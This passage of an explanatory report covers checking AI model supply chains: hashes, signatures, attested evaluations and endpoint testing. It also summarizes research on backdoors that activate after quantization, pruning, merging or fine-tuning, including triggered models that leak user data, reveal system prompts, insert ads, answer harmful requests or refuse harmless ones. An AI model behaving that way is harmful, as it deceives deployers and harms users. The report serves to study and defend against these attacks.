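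The company's later report went further, finding no unauthorized commit and no unauthorized package that had shipped, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Dubach cautions that the intruder may still have had the power to make changes. One credential involved in the attack was bound to the most privileged group in Kubernetes, the software that managed the clusters, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

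Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone received an altered model, but most deployers had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation to know that. A deployer who had recorded fingerprints of the model files in June could instead have downloaded the files again in August and checked them against those fingerprints.

### Hashes and pinned commits

Such a fingerprint is a cryptographic hash. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 16-gigabyte weight file produces a completely different hash. Finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts, and nobody knows a practical shortcut.

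Suppose a tester publishes the hash H(A₁) along with the test result, and the deployer computes H(A₂) from the files about to be loaded. If the two match, the files are the same and the test result applies to them. A match does not show who made the files or whether they are safe.

The deployer must get the reference hash from somewhere an attacker could not also change. A hash on the download page helps detect a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the hash. Someone also has to compare the hashes, and the unnoticed mismatch in the Caffe Model Zoo suggests that users may not.

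A hash mismatch does not always mean that the weights differ. Düzgün's tool for GGUF files can produce a cleaned copy that keeps the original weights, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). Removing the hidden data changes the file and therefore its hash. Copying the same weights into another format also changes the hash. In these cases the deployer would have to compare the weights directly or test the new file.

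Pinning a commit uses the same idea. Git computes a commit's identifier from the contents of the folder and its history, and represents a large weight file by its SHA-256 hash. A deployer who includes the identifier in the download request therefore asks for one exact version. If the publisher later changes the chat template, the deployer still gets the old one. If a stranger re-registers the account, the request fails unless the stranger has copied the original history, in which case it returns the original version.

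Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning. For sensitive systems, they also advise deployers to scan and verify the repository, then copy it to their own storage. The copy protects against later changes and against the publisher deleting the model.

A pin covers only what is in the pinned repository. The Hacker News reports that the imitation Privacy Filter's script looked up its next instructions on a public text-sharing site. The attackers could therefore change the malware without changing the repository or any of its hashes. Diffusers can also take a model's weights from one repository and its custom code from another, so the deployer then has to pin both.

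Hugging Face uses Git, which gives every version of a model a hash. Pinning a request to a hash is optional, and a request without a pin gets the latest version. It's hard to say how many deployers use pins, but the thousands of projects that Saraf and Balassiano identified suggest that many developers rely on names alone.

### What a signature proves

A hash identifies the files but not the publisher. A digital signature links the two. The publisher holds a private key and uses it to compute a signature σ from a message M. Anyone with the matching public key can check that

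Verify(public key, M, σ) = true,

and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a σ that passes for a different message.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in 2025, followed by a specification for the format. A model may consist of dozens of files, so the software hashes each one and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes the signature with the model. To verify the model, the deployer hashes the files again, compares the hashes with those in the manifest, looks for files that the manifest doesn't list, and checks the signature.

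The publisher can sign with an ordinary key or use Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore confirms that the signer controls an identity, such as an email account, issues a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and records the signature in a public log. The publisher then doesn't have to guard a key for years, and an organization can search the log for unauthorized signatures made in its name.

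The deployer must then check that the signer is the publisher they expected, because a valid signature proves only whose key or account somebody used to sign the files. The people behind Open-OSS could have put a valid Open-OSS signature on their imitation of Privacy Filter. A model with a backdoor in its weights can also carry a valid signature. Even an honest publisher may sign a model without knowing that someone tampered with the training data.

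The table shows which of these checks would catch each kind of mismatch, provided the deployer computes the hashes locally and knows which signer to expect.

| What goes wrong | Pinned commit | Hash from the tester's report | Signature from the expected publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The publisher uploads a new version under the same name | Deployer keeps the tested version | Mismatch | Valid, if the publisher signed both versions |
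| A stranger re-registers the account and uploads new files | Download fails | Mismatch | Missing or from the wrong signer |
| An intruder at the repository alters the files | Not reliable unless the deployer also checks the hashes | Mismatch | Invalid |
| The deployer chooses an imitation from the start | No help | Mismatch, if the tester examined the real model | Missing or from the wrong signer |
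| The publisher planted a backdoor before the test | No help | Match | Valid |

The first row shows that a signature can't replace a hash. The publisher's signature stays valid on every version the publisher has signed, including old ones with known faults, so the deployer still needs to know which version the tester examined.

Signing is much less common than hashing. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalog in 2025, but Hugging Face does not require publishers to sign, and most public models have no such signature. Until more publishers sign, deployers can't treat a missing signature as suspicious, so an imitator can easily leave one out.

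### Provenance records and bills of materials

A build provenance record describes how someone made an artifact. For the customer-service assistant, it could list the hash of the published model, the hash of the company's training data, the fine-tuning program and its settings, and the hash of the result. A second record could cover the step from the fine-tuned model to the 4-bit one. Together they would connect three artifacts whose hashes have nothing in common:

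H(published) → H(fine-tuned) → H(4-bit).

With these records, the company could see exactly which published version its assistant came from and what changed after the clean scan, but not whether the scan result still holds.

How much such a record can be trusted depends on who produced it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from ordinary software, defines build levels that reflect this. The first level requires only that a record exist, so the developer could have written anything in it. At the second, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates each build well enough that the people who requested it can't easily forge the record.

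A skeptic can sometimes check software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing the result bit by bit. This is harder for a large model, because repeating the training would be very expensive and small numerical differences between runs can lead to different weights. A record from a trusted build service is therefore often the best evidence available. Few public models have one, and many are published without naming the model they were derived from.

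An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model or product, such as base models, datasets, software libraries and licenses. Two established formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. A signature on a bill of materials shows who issued it, but the list may still be wrong or incomplete.

Its main use comes after a problem emerges. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, a company with good inventories can look up every product that contains it. But the writer of an inventory can list only what the trainer disclosed, and trainers often don't disclose their training data. (Legal duties to document a model are a separate matter.)

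### Evaluations with hardware attestation

Readers of a signed test report still have to trust that the tester ran the test properly and on the right model. Hardware attestation reduces the need for that trust. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that even the machine's owner can't easily inspect or alter. The processor hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

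An evaluation program in such an environment can hash the weights, run the tests and issue a signed record containing

H(program), H(model), H(test set), score.

A deployer who checks the processor's signature learns that this program, run on this model and these questions, produced this score. The deployer can then compare H(model) with the hash of the files it is about to load.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of this kind, which ran standard benchmarks on a Llama 3.1 model. The design also lets the trainer keep the weights secret from the tester, and the tester keep the questions secret from the trainer. That matters less for public models, whose weights anyone can download, than for commercial ones.

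Attestation moves trust to the chip's manufacturer and to the hardware's resistance to attack, and researchers have repeatedly broken protections of this sort. It also can't improve the test, so if the questions contain no trigger, the processor will certify a good score for a backdoored model. Processors with the necessary features are on sale, but attested evaluation is still mostly a research technique that public repositories do not routinely offer.

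### Testing a model that someone else hosts

Some deployers never handle the weights. If the customer-service company rents its model through an endpoint (an online service that runs the model and returns its replies), it has no file to hash. The provider might have quantized the model to save money, or fine-tuned it, without telling anyone. The company can only check for such changes by comparing the endpoint's replies with those of the published model.

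A direct comparison won't work, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and the same model gives different replies to the same prompt. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore compare distributions of replies. Let P be the distribution from the published weights, which the tester runs on a trusted machine, and Q the distribution from the endpoint. The tester sends the same prompts to both, several times each, and estimates the maximum mean discrepancy,

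MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are two independent replies from P, y and y′ are two from Q, and k measures how similar two replies are. If P and Q are the same, replies from different sources are as similar on average as replies from one source, so the result is zero. Gao and colleagues got good results with a simple k that compares two texts position by position.

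Suppose the published model answers a prompt with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the endpoint answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%. If k is 1 when two answers match and 0 when they don't, its expected value is the probability of a match. That probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two answers from the published model, 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for two from the endpoint, and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 for one from each. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

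Even when the models are identical, the estimated discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, because the number of replies is limited. To see how large it could be by chance, the tester can shuffle the labels "published" and "endpoint" among the replies to each prompt, recompute the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. When the models are identical, this test has a 5% risk of a false alarm.

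Gao and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves, for instance by quantizing them or adding a watermark. With an average of ten replies per prompt, it had a median detection rate of 77.4%. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two of the eleven.

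A difference in the replies doesn't prove that the provider deliberately swapped the model, because a different chat template or a mistake in the provider's software could also cause one. But in each case, customers aren't using the published model under its standard settings, so a test of the published model may not describe what they get.

The test is weaker against a provider that changes the model only some of the time. If a share q of requests goes to a different model with distribution R and the rest go to the published one, then

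MMD²(P, Q) = q² · MMD²(P, R).

When only one request in ten goes to a different model, the discrepancy is a hundredth of what it would be for a full replacement. In the yes-or-no example, it would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the tester would need far more replies to notice it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined partial substitution and quantization in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that tests based only on text often have difficulty detecting either. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigns to each token is more sensitive, but many endpoints don't return them.

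A provider could also send requests to a different model only when they contain a secret phrase, and a tester who never used the phrase would see a perfect match. If the published weights contain a backdoor, an endpoint that serves them will reproduce it and correctly pass the test.

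## What compression and merging do to a tested model

A matching hash confirms that the customer-service company has the files the tester examined. The company then rounds the weights to 4 bits, so the deployed model can give a different answer from the tested one to the same input. Most of these differences are accidents of rounding, but a malicious trainer can plan one in advance.

### How small changes to the weights alter an answer

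Rounding turns many different weights into the same stored value. With a scale factor of 0.125, as in the earlier 4-bit example, every weight between 0.3125 and 0.4375 becomes 0.375.

Suppose a toy model decides which refund requests need a member of staff. It looks for three features in a request and adds up the weights of those it finds. It sends the request to staff if the total is above zero and approves the refund if the total is below zero. The published weights are 0.43, 0.43 and −0.82, which 4-bit rounding turns into 0.375, 0.375 and −0.875.

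| Features present | Total, published model | Total, 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.43 | 0.375 |
| Third only | −0.82 | −0.875 |
| First and second | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| First and third | −0.39 | −0.5 |
| All three | 0.04 | −0.125 |

The two models disagree only when all three features appear together. The published model then sends the request to staff, but the 4-bit model approves it. With 8-bit rounding, the total would be 0.039 and the decision would stay the same.

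Another published model, with weights 0.32, 0.32 and −0.90, rounds to the same 4-bit model. Its total for all three features is −0.26, so it approves the request that the first model sends to staff. Two published models can therefore give different results in a test and become identical after compression.

Pruning can reverse a decision by removing many small weights that matter together. If one feature has a weight of 0.30 and four others have weights of −0.08 each, the total for all five is −0.02. Removing every weight smaller than 0.1 in magnitude changes the total to 0.30, so its sign flips from negative to positive.

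A merged model can give an answer that neither original model gives. For example, suppose two models each multiply their input by two weights, one per layer. The first model's weights are 3 and −1, and the second's are −1 and 3, so both turn an input of 1 into −3. Averaging the weights in each layer gives 1 and 1, so the merged model turns the same input into 1.

### The first test with all three parties

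An attacker can cause such a change on purpose with an adaptation-activated backdoor, whose trigger works only after compression. Tian and colleagues ran the first full test of this with a trainer, a tester and a deployer. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, and GTSRB, a set of more than 50,000 pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The trigger was a white square. For each of three common networks, they trained five models per image set, each with a different target class, and quantized them from 32 bits to 8 with a standard tool. The table gives averages over the five models.

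| Images and network | Correct on images with the trigger, before | Attack success rate, after | Correct on ordinary images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 91.7% | 99.7% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 91.1% | 99.8% | 91.4% |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 97.2% | 88.1% | 97.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 97.8% | 73.9% | 97.7% |

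Before quantization, adding the white square lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. Quantization then lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than half a point, so a deployer who checked only that accuracy would have been satisfied.

The backdoor did not always work. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its success rate had a standard deviation of 37 points across the five models, which is consistent with the backdoor nearly always working in four models and nearly always failing in one.

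The deployer's choice of calibration data also affected the attack's success rate. The quantization tool runs the model on these sample images to set some of its scale factors. When Tian and colleagues calibrated with photographs of house numbers instead of training images, the attack success rate for VGG-16 on traffic signs fell from 88.1% to 56.5%. In three of the other five cases, the rate stayed above 94%.

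Pruning gave similar results. With 30% of the network removed, attack success rates ranged from 89.5% to 99.4%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to about four points, more than under quantization, but deployers expect some loss from pruning.

Tian and colleagues then took the tester's role and ran two detectors on the models before compression. MNTD, which learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, caught 72% of ordinary backdoors on average at a threshold that allowed one false alarm in ten. It caught 43% of the models whose backdoors were dormant until quantization. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, scored an AUC between 0.80 and 1.00 on ordinary backdoors and between 0.18 and 0.60 on dormant ones. An AUC far below 0.5 means the detector generally gave backdoored models lower suspicion scores than clean ones. Tian and colleagues suspect that preparing a model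 for compression lowers its suspicion score whether or not it has a backdoor.

Each score for the hidden backdoors is rough because it comes from only five backdoored models and ten clean ones. MNTD's 43% means the tester had some chance of noticing a problem, even though the backdoor was inactive.

### Language models

*ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026) credits Egashira and colleagues with the first such attack on language models, in 2024. Most later versions need no trigger phrase because compression itself activates the attack. The compressed model then misbehaves on ordinary requests, for example by inserting an advertisement into its answers or refusing harmless questions.

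Seo and colleagues retested three of these attacks on four models with 1.5 billion to 3 billion weights, averaging results over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. In a Qwen model, quantization raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0–15% to 82–88%. In a Llama model, one attack raised refusals of ordinary requests from 0% to 95%. Other results were weaker. For example, the first attack inserted the advertisement into only 22% of the Qwen model's answers. One attacked Gemma model already answered 67% of harmful requests at full precision, so even a simple test of the published files would have exposed it.

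Each of these attacks relied on one kind of adaptation. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026), an October study from ETH Zurich, reproduced a quantization attack that succeeded 96% of the time after 4-bit rounding but only 1% of the time after pruning, so it would rarely have affected a deployer who pruned the model. The study then tested whether a single published model could misbehave after any of several adaptations.

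The answer was mostly yes. Zhan and colleagues took four models with roughly 4 billion to 8 billion weights and made a separate version of each for each of three hidden behaviors: answering harmful requests, mentioning a fast-food brand, and a true backdoor in which a three-word phrase made the model reply in Chinese. They applied 13 adaptations to each of the twelve attacked models, for 156 settings, and counted how often the attack success rate passed 20%.

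| Adaptation | Settings | Over 20% | 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of 4-bit quantization | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Five kinds of pruning | 60 | 47 | 13 |
| Three kinds of merging | 36 | 33 | 3 |
| All | 156 | 137 | 19 |

Before adaptation, the attack success rate was at most 6% for two of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The highest rate among the other two was 13%, for a Qwen2.5 model that had answered 11% of harmful requests before anyone tampered with it.

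Many results were far above the low 20% threshold. FP4, a simple 4-bit format, produced a rate of at least 89% in all twelve models. Merging with a safe model did not reliably weaken the behavior either. The attacked Llama model answered 6% of harmful requests and its merging partner no more than 3%, but one common merging method produced a model that answered 98%.

### Where the attack failed, and what might give it away

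Ten of the 19 failures came from two pruning methods that remove whole layers, and the other nine were scattered. For instance, the 4-bit GGUF format activated the brand mention in Qwen3 only 10% of the time, and one merging method did so only 1%.

Small choices by the deployer could determine how often the model mentioned the brand. After quantization with GPTQ, which uses sample text for calibration, the Llama model mentioned the brand in 16% of its answers when the sample came from C4, a collection of web text. When the sample came from another collection, the Pile, the rate was 95%. With Wanda, a pruning method, the rate was 2% after removing a tenth of the weights and 98% after removing three tenths. The deployer cannot know in advance which settings are safe, and a trainer who cannot predict the settings may still succeed under most of them.

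Using more bits helped in the main experiment, where 8-bit GPTQ activated the brand mention only 3% of the time. But a variant of the attack reached 78% with another 8-bit format, and Tian and colleagues' image backdoors all worked at 8 bits.

Some of the attacked models had also lost general ability. The Llama model with the three-word trigger fell from 63.4 to 47.6 on a programming test, and its average over five benchmarks fell from 68.5 to 62.3. A tester who compared it with the public Llama model would have reason to look more closely. But the loss would not prove an attack, because honest fine-tuning can also weaken skills that the training data barely covers. The Llama model that mentioned the fast-food brand averaged 69.3, slightly better than the original, and Qwen3's average never fell by more than 4.5 points.

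### What honest compression changes

Zhan and colleagues also compressed the original Llama model, which contained no attack. Its average score fell from 68.5 to 67.2 with one 4-bit method and to 66.4 with GPTQ. Some individual scores changed more. GPTQ lowered the programming score from 63.4 to 55.5 but barely changed the mathematics score, and removing a fifth of the weights raised the mathematics score from 69.4 to 75.9.

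None of the five benchmarks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A compressed model could keep its scores in mathematics and general knowledge while refusing harmful requests less reliably or refusing more harmless ones. The statistical test that Gao, Liang and Guestrin used on commercial endpoints could often distinguish a quantized model from the original by its replies. Ordinary quantization therefore changes what a model writes, but the test does not measure whether the new replies are less safe.

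In the October results, Zhan and colleagues counted an attack on harmful requests as successful whenever the model did not refuse, but they did not report how often an untampered model fails to refuse after the same compression. Some of the increase could therefore be ordinary damage from compression, particularly when pruning removed whole layers. Such damage is much less likely to explain the other two behaviors, because it would have to make an untampered model start mentioning a fast-food brand or switch to Chinese after a particular phrase.

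### Testing the final form

Tian and colleagues' results support their advice to test the model after compression. On the three CIFAR-10 networks, MNTD's AUC rose from 0.49 to 0.89, from 0.77 to 0.99 and from 0.87 to 1.00 after quantization.

However, some detectors do not work on the model's final form. Neural Cleanse relies on computing how a small change to the input would affect the output, which rounding makes hard, so Tian and colleagues did not run it on their quantized models. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) reports that the success of backdoor defenses on quantized models depends on the dataset, and cites an earlier evaluation in which four defenses did worse after quantization. Waiting until after compression to test can therefore make the backdoor detectable by some tests while ruling out others.

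The larger difficulty is that an attack can depend on a trigger. When Zhan and colleagues stored the attacked Llama model in NF4, another 4-bit format, it replied in Chinese to 95% of prompts containing the three-word phrase and to none without it. A deployer could test that exact file on thousands of ordinary questions and see nothing wrong. Testing the final form works much better against attacks that need no trigger, since most trial users will notice a model that mentions the same restaurant in nearly every answer.

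The recommendation also moves work from one tester to many deployers. A repository can test a published model once, but its users may compress it with dozens of methods and settings. Testers can infer little about one compressed version from testing another, as the results with different calibration texts showed.

### Comparing the model before and after

A paired test runs the original and the adapted model on the same inputs and looks at the cases where they differ. Let *b* be the number of inputs that the original handles correctly and the adapted model gets wrong, and *c* the number where the reverse happens. If compression only adds noise, without making the model worse overall, each changed result is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance of seeing at least *b* losses among *n* = *b* + *c* changes is then

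P = [C(n, b) + C(n, b + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With ten losses and one gain, P is (11 + 1) / 2,048, or 0.6%, so noise would be an unlikely explanation. For this calculation, the tester should make both models always choose their most likely next token, since otherwise some answers would change by chance even without compression.

*Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for adapters. The deployer runs the same adapter with the full-precision base model and with the quantized base it plans to use, counts the decisions that become wrong with the quantized base, and compares the count with a limit set in advance. The weight statistics of an attacked adapter stayed close to those of a harmless one, so inspecting the weights was not enough to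 detect the attack.

The test requires a modest amount of computing. If a reply takes two seconds, running 3,000 prompts through both models takes 12,000 seconds, or three hours and twenty minutes, and processing several prompts at once would shorten that. The deployer needs a graphics card large enough for the original model, perhaps rented for an afternoon. Judging the replies is probably more work, unless each question has a known correct answer that a program can check. The deployer also has to repeat the test after changing the compression method or its settings.

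An intermediary that publishes quantized models is well placed to run the test because it has both versions. Thousands of users may download the same compressed file, and they could all use one result if the intermediary published it with the file's hash. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) shows that whoever quantizes a model can plant a backdoor through the choice of which weights to round up and which to round down. Users therefore need some check of this sort on a model that somebody else compressed, even if the original has no backdoor.

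A repository could catch some of these attacks by compressing each popular model in one or two standard ways and testing the results. Testing after FP4 quantization would have exposed all eight triggerless models in the October study, which would also have warned deployers who planned to prune or merge them. An attacker who prepares for more adaptations gives testers more places to find the attack. But an attack aimed only at pruning would probably get past a repository that tried only quantization. A pruning attack that Zhan and colleagues reproduced succeeded 67% of the time after pruning and 8% after 4-bit quantization.

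Paired testing could make a trigger easier to recognize, but the tester would still have to try the right phrase. Hughes and colleagues had trouble telling planted triggers from general jailbreaks, which make any version of a model misbehave. A phrase that affects only the compressed model is much more suspicious than one that affects both versions.

### Changing how the weights are rounded

Deployers can also try to stop the backdoor from activating, without knowing whether there is one. Li, Cai and colleagues, in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, proposed the first practical defense of this kind in 2024. Their method, EFRAP, depends on the fact that a weight does not have to go to the nearest stored value. Write the rounding as

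Q(W) = s · (⌊W / s⌋ + R),

where ⌊W / s⌋ is W / s rounded down and R is 0 or 1 for each weight. Ordinary rounding chooses R to keep each individual error as small as possible. An attacker can predict those choices and rely on them.

In the toy refund model, ordinary rounding turns both weights of 0.43 into 0.375. If they are rounded up to 0.5 instead, a request with all three features scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.875 = 0.125 and goes to staff again, as in the published model.

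Reversing the rounding of every weight would break the attacker's plan but could also damage the model. EFRAP therefore favors reversing the rounding of the weights with the largest rounding errors, which Li and colleagues found to be most closely tied to the backdoor, while also trying to keep each layer's output on ordinary inputs, Q(W)x, close to the full-precision output, Wx. This requires a sample of ordinary, unlabeled images, about 1% of the data. Quantizing one ResNet-18 took seven minutes on a single graphics card.

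On CIFAR-10, 4-bit EFRAP cut the attack success rate of the backdoor developed by Tian and colleagues from 99.5% to 2.8%, while accuracy rose from 90.3% to 90.9%. Across two image sets, three attacks and two bit widths, the success rate after EFRAP never exceeded 4.3%. Li and colleagues also tried an attack designed with reversed rounding in mind. It succeeded 98.6% of the time when they reversed the rounding of every weight, but only 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of only some weights.

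EFRAP's developers tested it on image classifiers. According to Seo and colleagues, the method doesn't suit language models well because a language model builds on its own earlier words, so errors accumulate. Several newer defenses are designed for language models. The simplest adds a little random noise to the weights before rounding, so that some round to a different stored value. FlipGuard modifies the weights with large rounding errors, and QuantGuard searches for better rounding choices. QVec, the method in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026), counteracts the overall shift that quantization causes in the weights. A correction can leave the backdoor working if it is too weak or harm accuracy if it is too strong.

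Seo and colleagues' own defense, ReQOR, leaves the rounded weights alone and adds a correction to what they compute. It feeds the same input z to the full-precision and quantized versions of each part of the model, and records the difference

c(z) = f_full(z) − f_quantized(z).

After doing this for 50 ordinary prompts, it finds the directions in which the differences are largest. The repaired part then computes

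f_quantized(z) + c(z)P,

where P keeps only the portion of the difference that lies along those directions. Restoring the 32 strongest directions in each part reduced one attack from 76% to 0%, whereas 32 random directions left it at 64%.

The table compares the defenses in Seo and colleagues' tests. The first column of results gives the worst average left by the three earlier attacks. The second covers a newer attack, which distorts the scale used to round the weights. The last gives the change in points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with the undefended quantized model.

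| Defense | Earlier attacks, worst case | Newer attack | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68% | 0 |
| Random noise | 11% | 59% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| FlipGuard | 33% | Not reported | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QVec | 6% | 66% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| QuantGuard | 63% | 69% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 12% | 7% | +0.5 to +2.3 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11% | 0.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 |

The worst-case figure makes QuantGuard look weaker than it usually was, since it left 4% or less everywhere except in one Gemma model. The column for the newer attack is more worrying, because three defenses that mostly worked on the earlier attacks had little effect on the newer one. ReQOR did much better, but its developers ran the comparison and did not test it against an attacker who had planned for it. The 32-direction version adds about 3% to the memory a quantized model needs. Restoring all directions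 takes an average of 4.9 gigabytes instead of 2.8, which loses much of the memory saved by quantization.

EFRAP and ReQOR both treat the full-precision model's behavior as correct. This makes sense if the backdoor appears only after compression. But if the published model already has an ordinary backdoor, a method that keeps the compressed model's behavior close to the original's may preserve the backdoor too.

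### The company's 4-bit step

The company's staff tried only the 4-bit assistant, so they could not tell which of its mistakes came from quantization. To find out, the company can keep the fine-tuned 16-bit model and give both versions the same 300 refund requests, all of which company policy rejects.

Suppose the 16-bit model wrongly approves three of them and the 4-bit model wrongly approves twelve, including two of the same three. The 4-bit model then has ten losses and one gain, as in the earlier calculation, so the company should suspect the compression. It could try another 4-bit method and repeat the test, or use 8 bits, which would take about 8 gigabytes instead of 4.

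If the two models agree on all 300 requests, the company has some evidence that quantization did not affect ordinary refund decisions. The test would still miss an adaptation-activated backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. It would also miss any harm done by fine-tuning, since both models would make the same mistakes.

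## What fine-tuning and adapters do to a tested model

The customer-service company has to compare the fine-tuned model with the published one to learn how fine-tuning changed its assistant. A tester has examined only the published model.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor in the published model, leave it working, or bring out a planted behavior that the published model never showed. It can also make an untampered model more willing to answer harmful requests.

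### When a planted behavior fades and when it lasts

Fine-tuning on clean data sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a Google language model with 1.8 billion weights. One exact request for encryption code made the model write a program containing a fixed secret key, which an attacker would know. With the two largest adapters they tried, the model reproduced all 100 characters of a key. After further fine-tuning on ordinary programming examples, no part of the key appeared.

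The key had not just slipped to second place among the model's possible answers. Lin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln q(xᵢ)),

where q(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the i-th of the N tokens in the planted answer. A perplexity of 1 means that the model is certain of every token, and 1,000 means that it is about as unsure as if it were picking from 1,000 equally likely tokens. For the 100-character key, perplexity rose from 1.04 to more than 1,000.

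This contradicts *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which backdoors persisted through safety training. Lin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, their planted answer was unlike anything in the later training data, whereas Hubinger's backdoors were close to what safety training covers. Second, Hubinger and colleagues accepted any insecure code or a short hostile phrase as evidence that the backdoor had survived, while Lin and colleagues required an exact copy of a 100-character key, which is easier to break than a general tendency.

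Backdoors in AI agents have proved much harder to remove. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) took agents that sent a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared, and fine-tuned them on clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in agents that used software tools for airline bookings and similar tasks. It stayed at 100% in web-browsing agents, which were fine-tuned on a clean version of the same data that had carried the backdoor. The agents also got better at their intended tasks, so a developer watching only task scores would not have noticed the backdoor.

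*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a result between these extremes. The trigger is the length of the input, so the input needs no unusual word or phrase. Once the input passed a set length, the model revealed its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a deployer writes for it. A few tokens past that length, it did so every time. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic, the backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a check on the new task would not have revealed that the backdoor still worked.

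How the trainer planted the backdoor also matters. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, put several kinds into small language models that judge whether film reviews are positive. The trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then fine-tuned each model twice, once on clean film reviews and once on mathematics and programming with some clean reviews mixed in. These are the attack success rates for a Llama model with 1 billion weights:

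| Kind of backdoor | At release | After clean reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen for high success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit to the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Designed to survive fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the ordinary backdoor but had no effect on the one designed to last. A deployer can't know which kind a model has, so fine-tuning is not a dependable way to remove a backdoor. Cui and colleagues also report persistence, the success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate at release. This measure can be misleading, because the edited model scores 100% even though its trigger works only about half the time.

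### Why the results differ

Each step of fine-tuning moves the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the deployer's examples. Call that error L_task, and let L_b measure how far the model is from producing the planted behavior. With a step size η, one step changes L_b by approximately

−η · (∇L_b · ∇L_task),

where ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of how fast each error changes with each weight. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on clean data strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and the step does little to the backdoor.

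Clean data contains no trigger, so training on it often doesn't remove the backdoored behavior. Boisvert and colleagues saw this when they trained a backdoored shop assistant by reinforcement learning on retail tasks. After three rounds, the agent completed 45.3% of its tasks, up from 35.4%, but its attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, which an agent can do while also leaking the customer's details.

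Cui and colleagues measured how closely the two gradients agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Agreement was 0.20 for an ordinary backdoor, which fell from 100% to 70% in their smallest model, and 0.60 for the lasting backdoor, which stayed at 100%. This supports the general idea, but 0.20 is positive, so the formula would predict that the ordinary backdoor strengthens slightly, when in fact it weakened. The measurement covers only part of the network at one moment, and gradients change over thousands of steps.

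Fine-tuning that preserves a model's old skill can also preserve a backdoor attached to that skill. When Cui and colleagues updated all the weights of a Qwen model on mathematics and programming alone, the lasting backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. Mixing clean reviews into the training brought accuracy back to 88% and the backdoor's success rate back to 100%. Freezing part of the network kept review accuracy at 95% and the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but the model passed only 9.8% of programming tests, compared with about 46% with the other methods.

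More training on clean data does not necessarily remove a backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained their booking agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, and the backdoor survived in all three cases. But each set contained the same 70 airline examples, and the rest covered general tool use. We can therefore infer little about what thousands of examples from the agent's own job would do.

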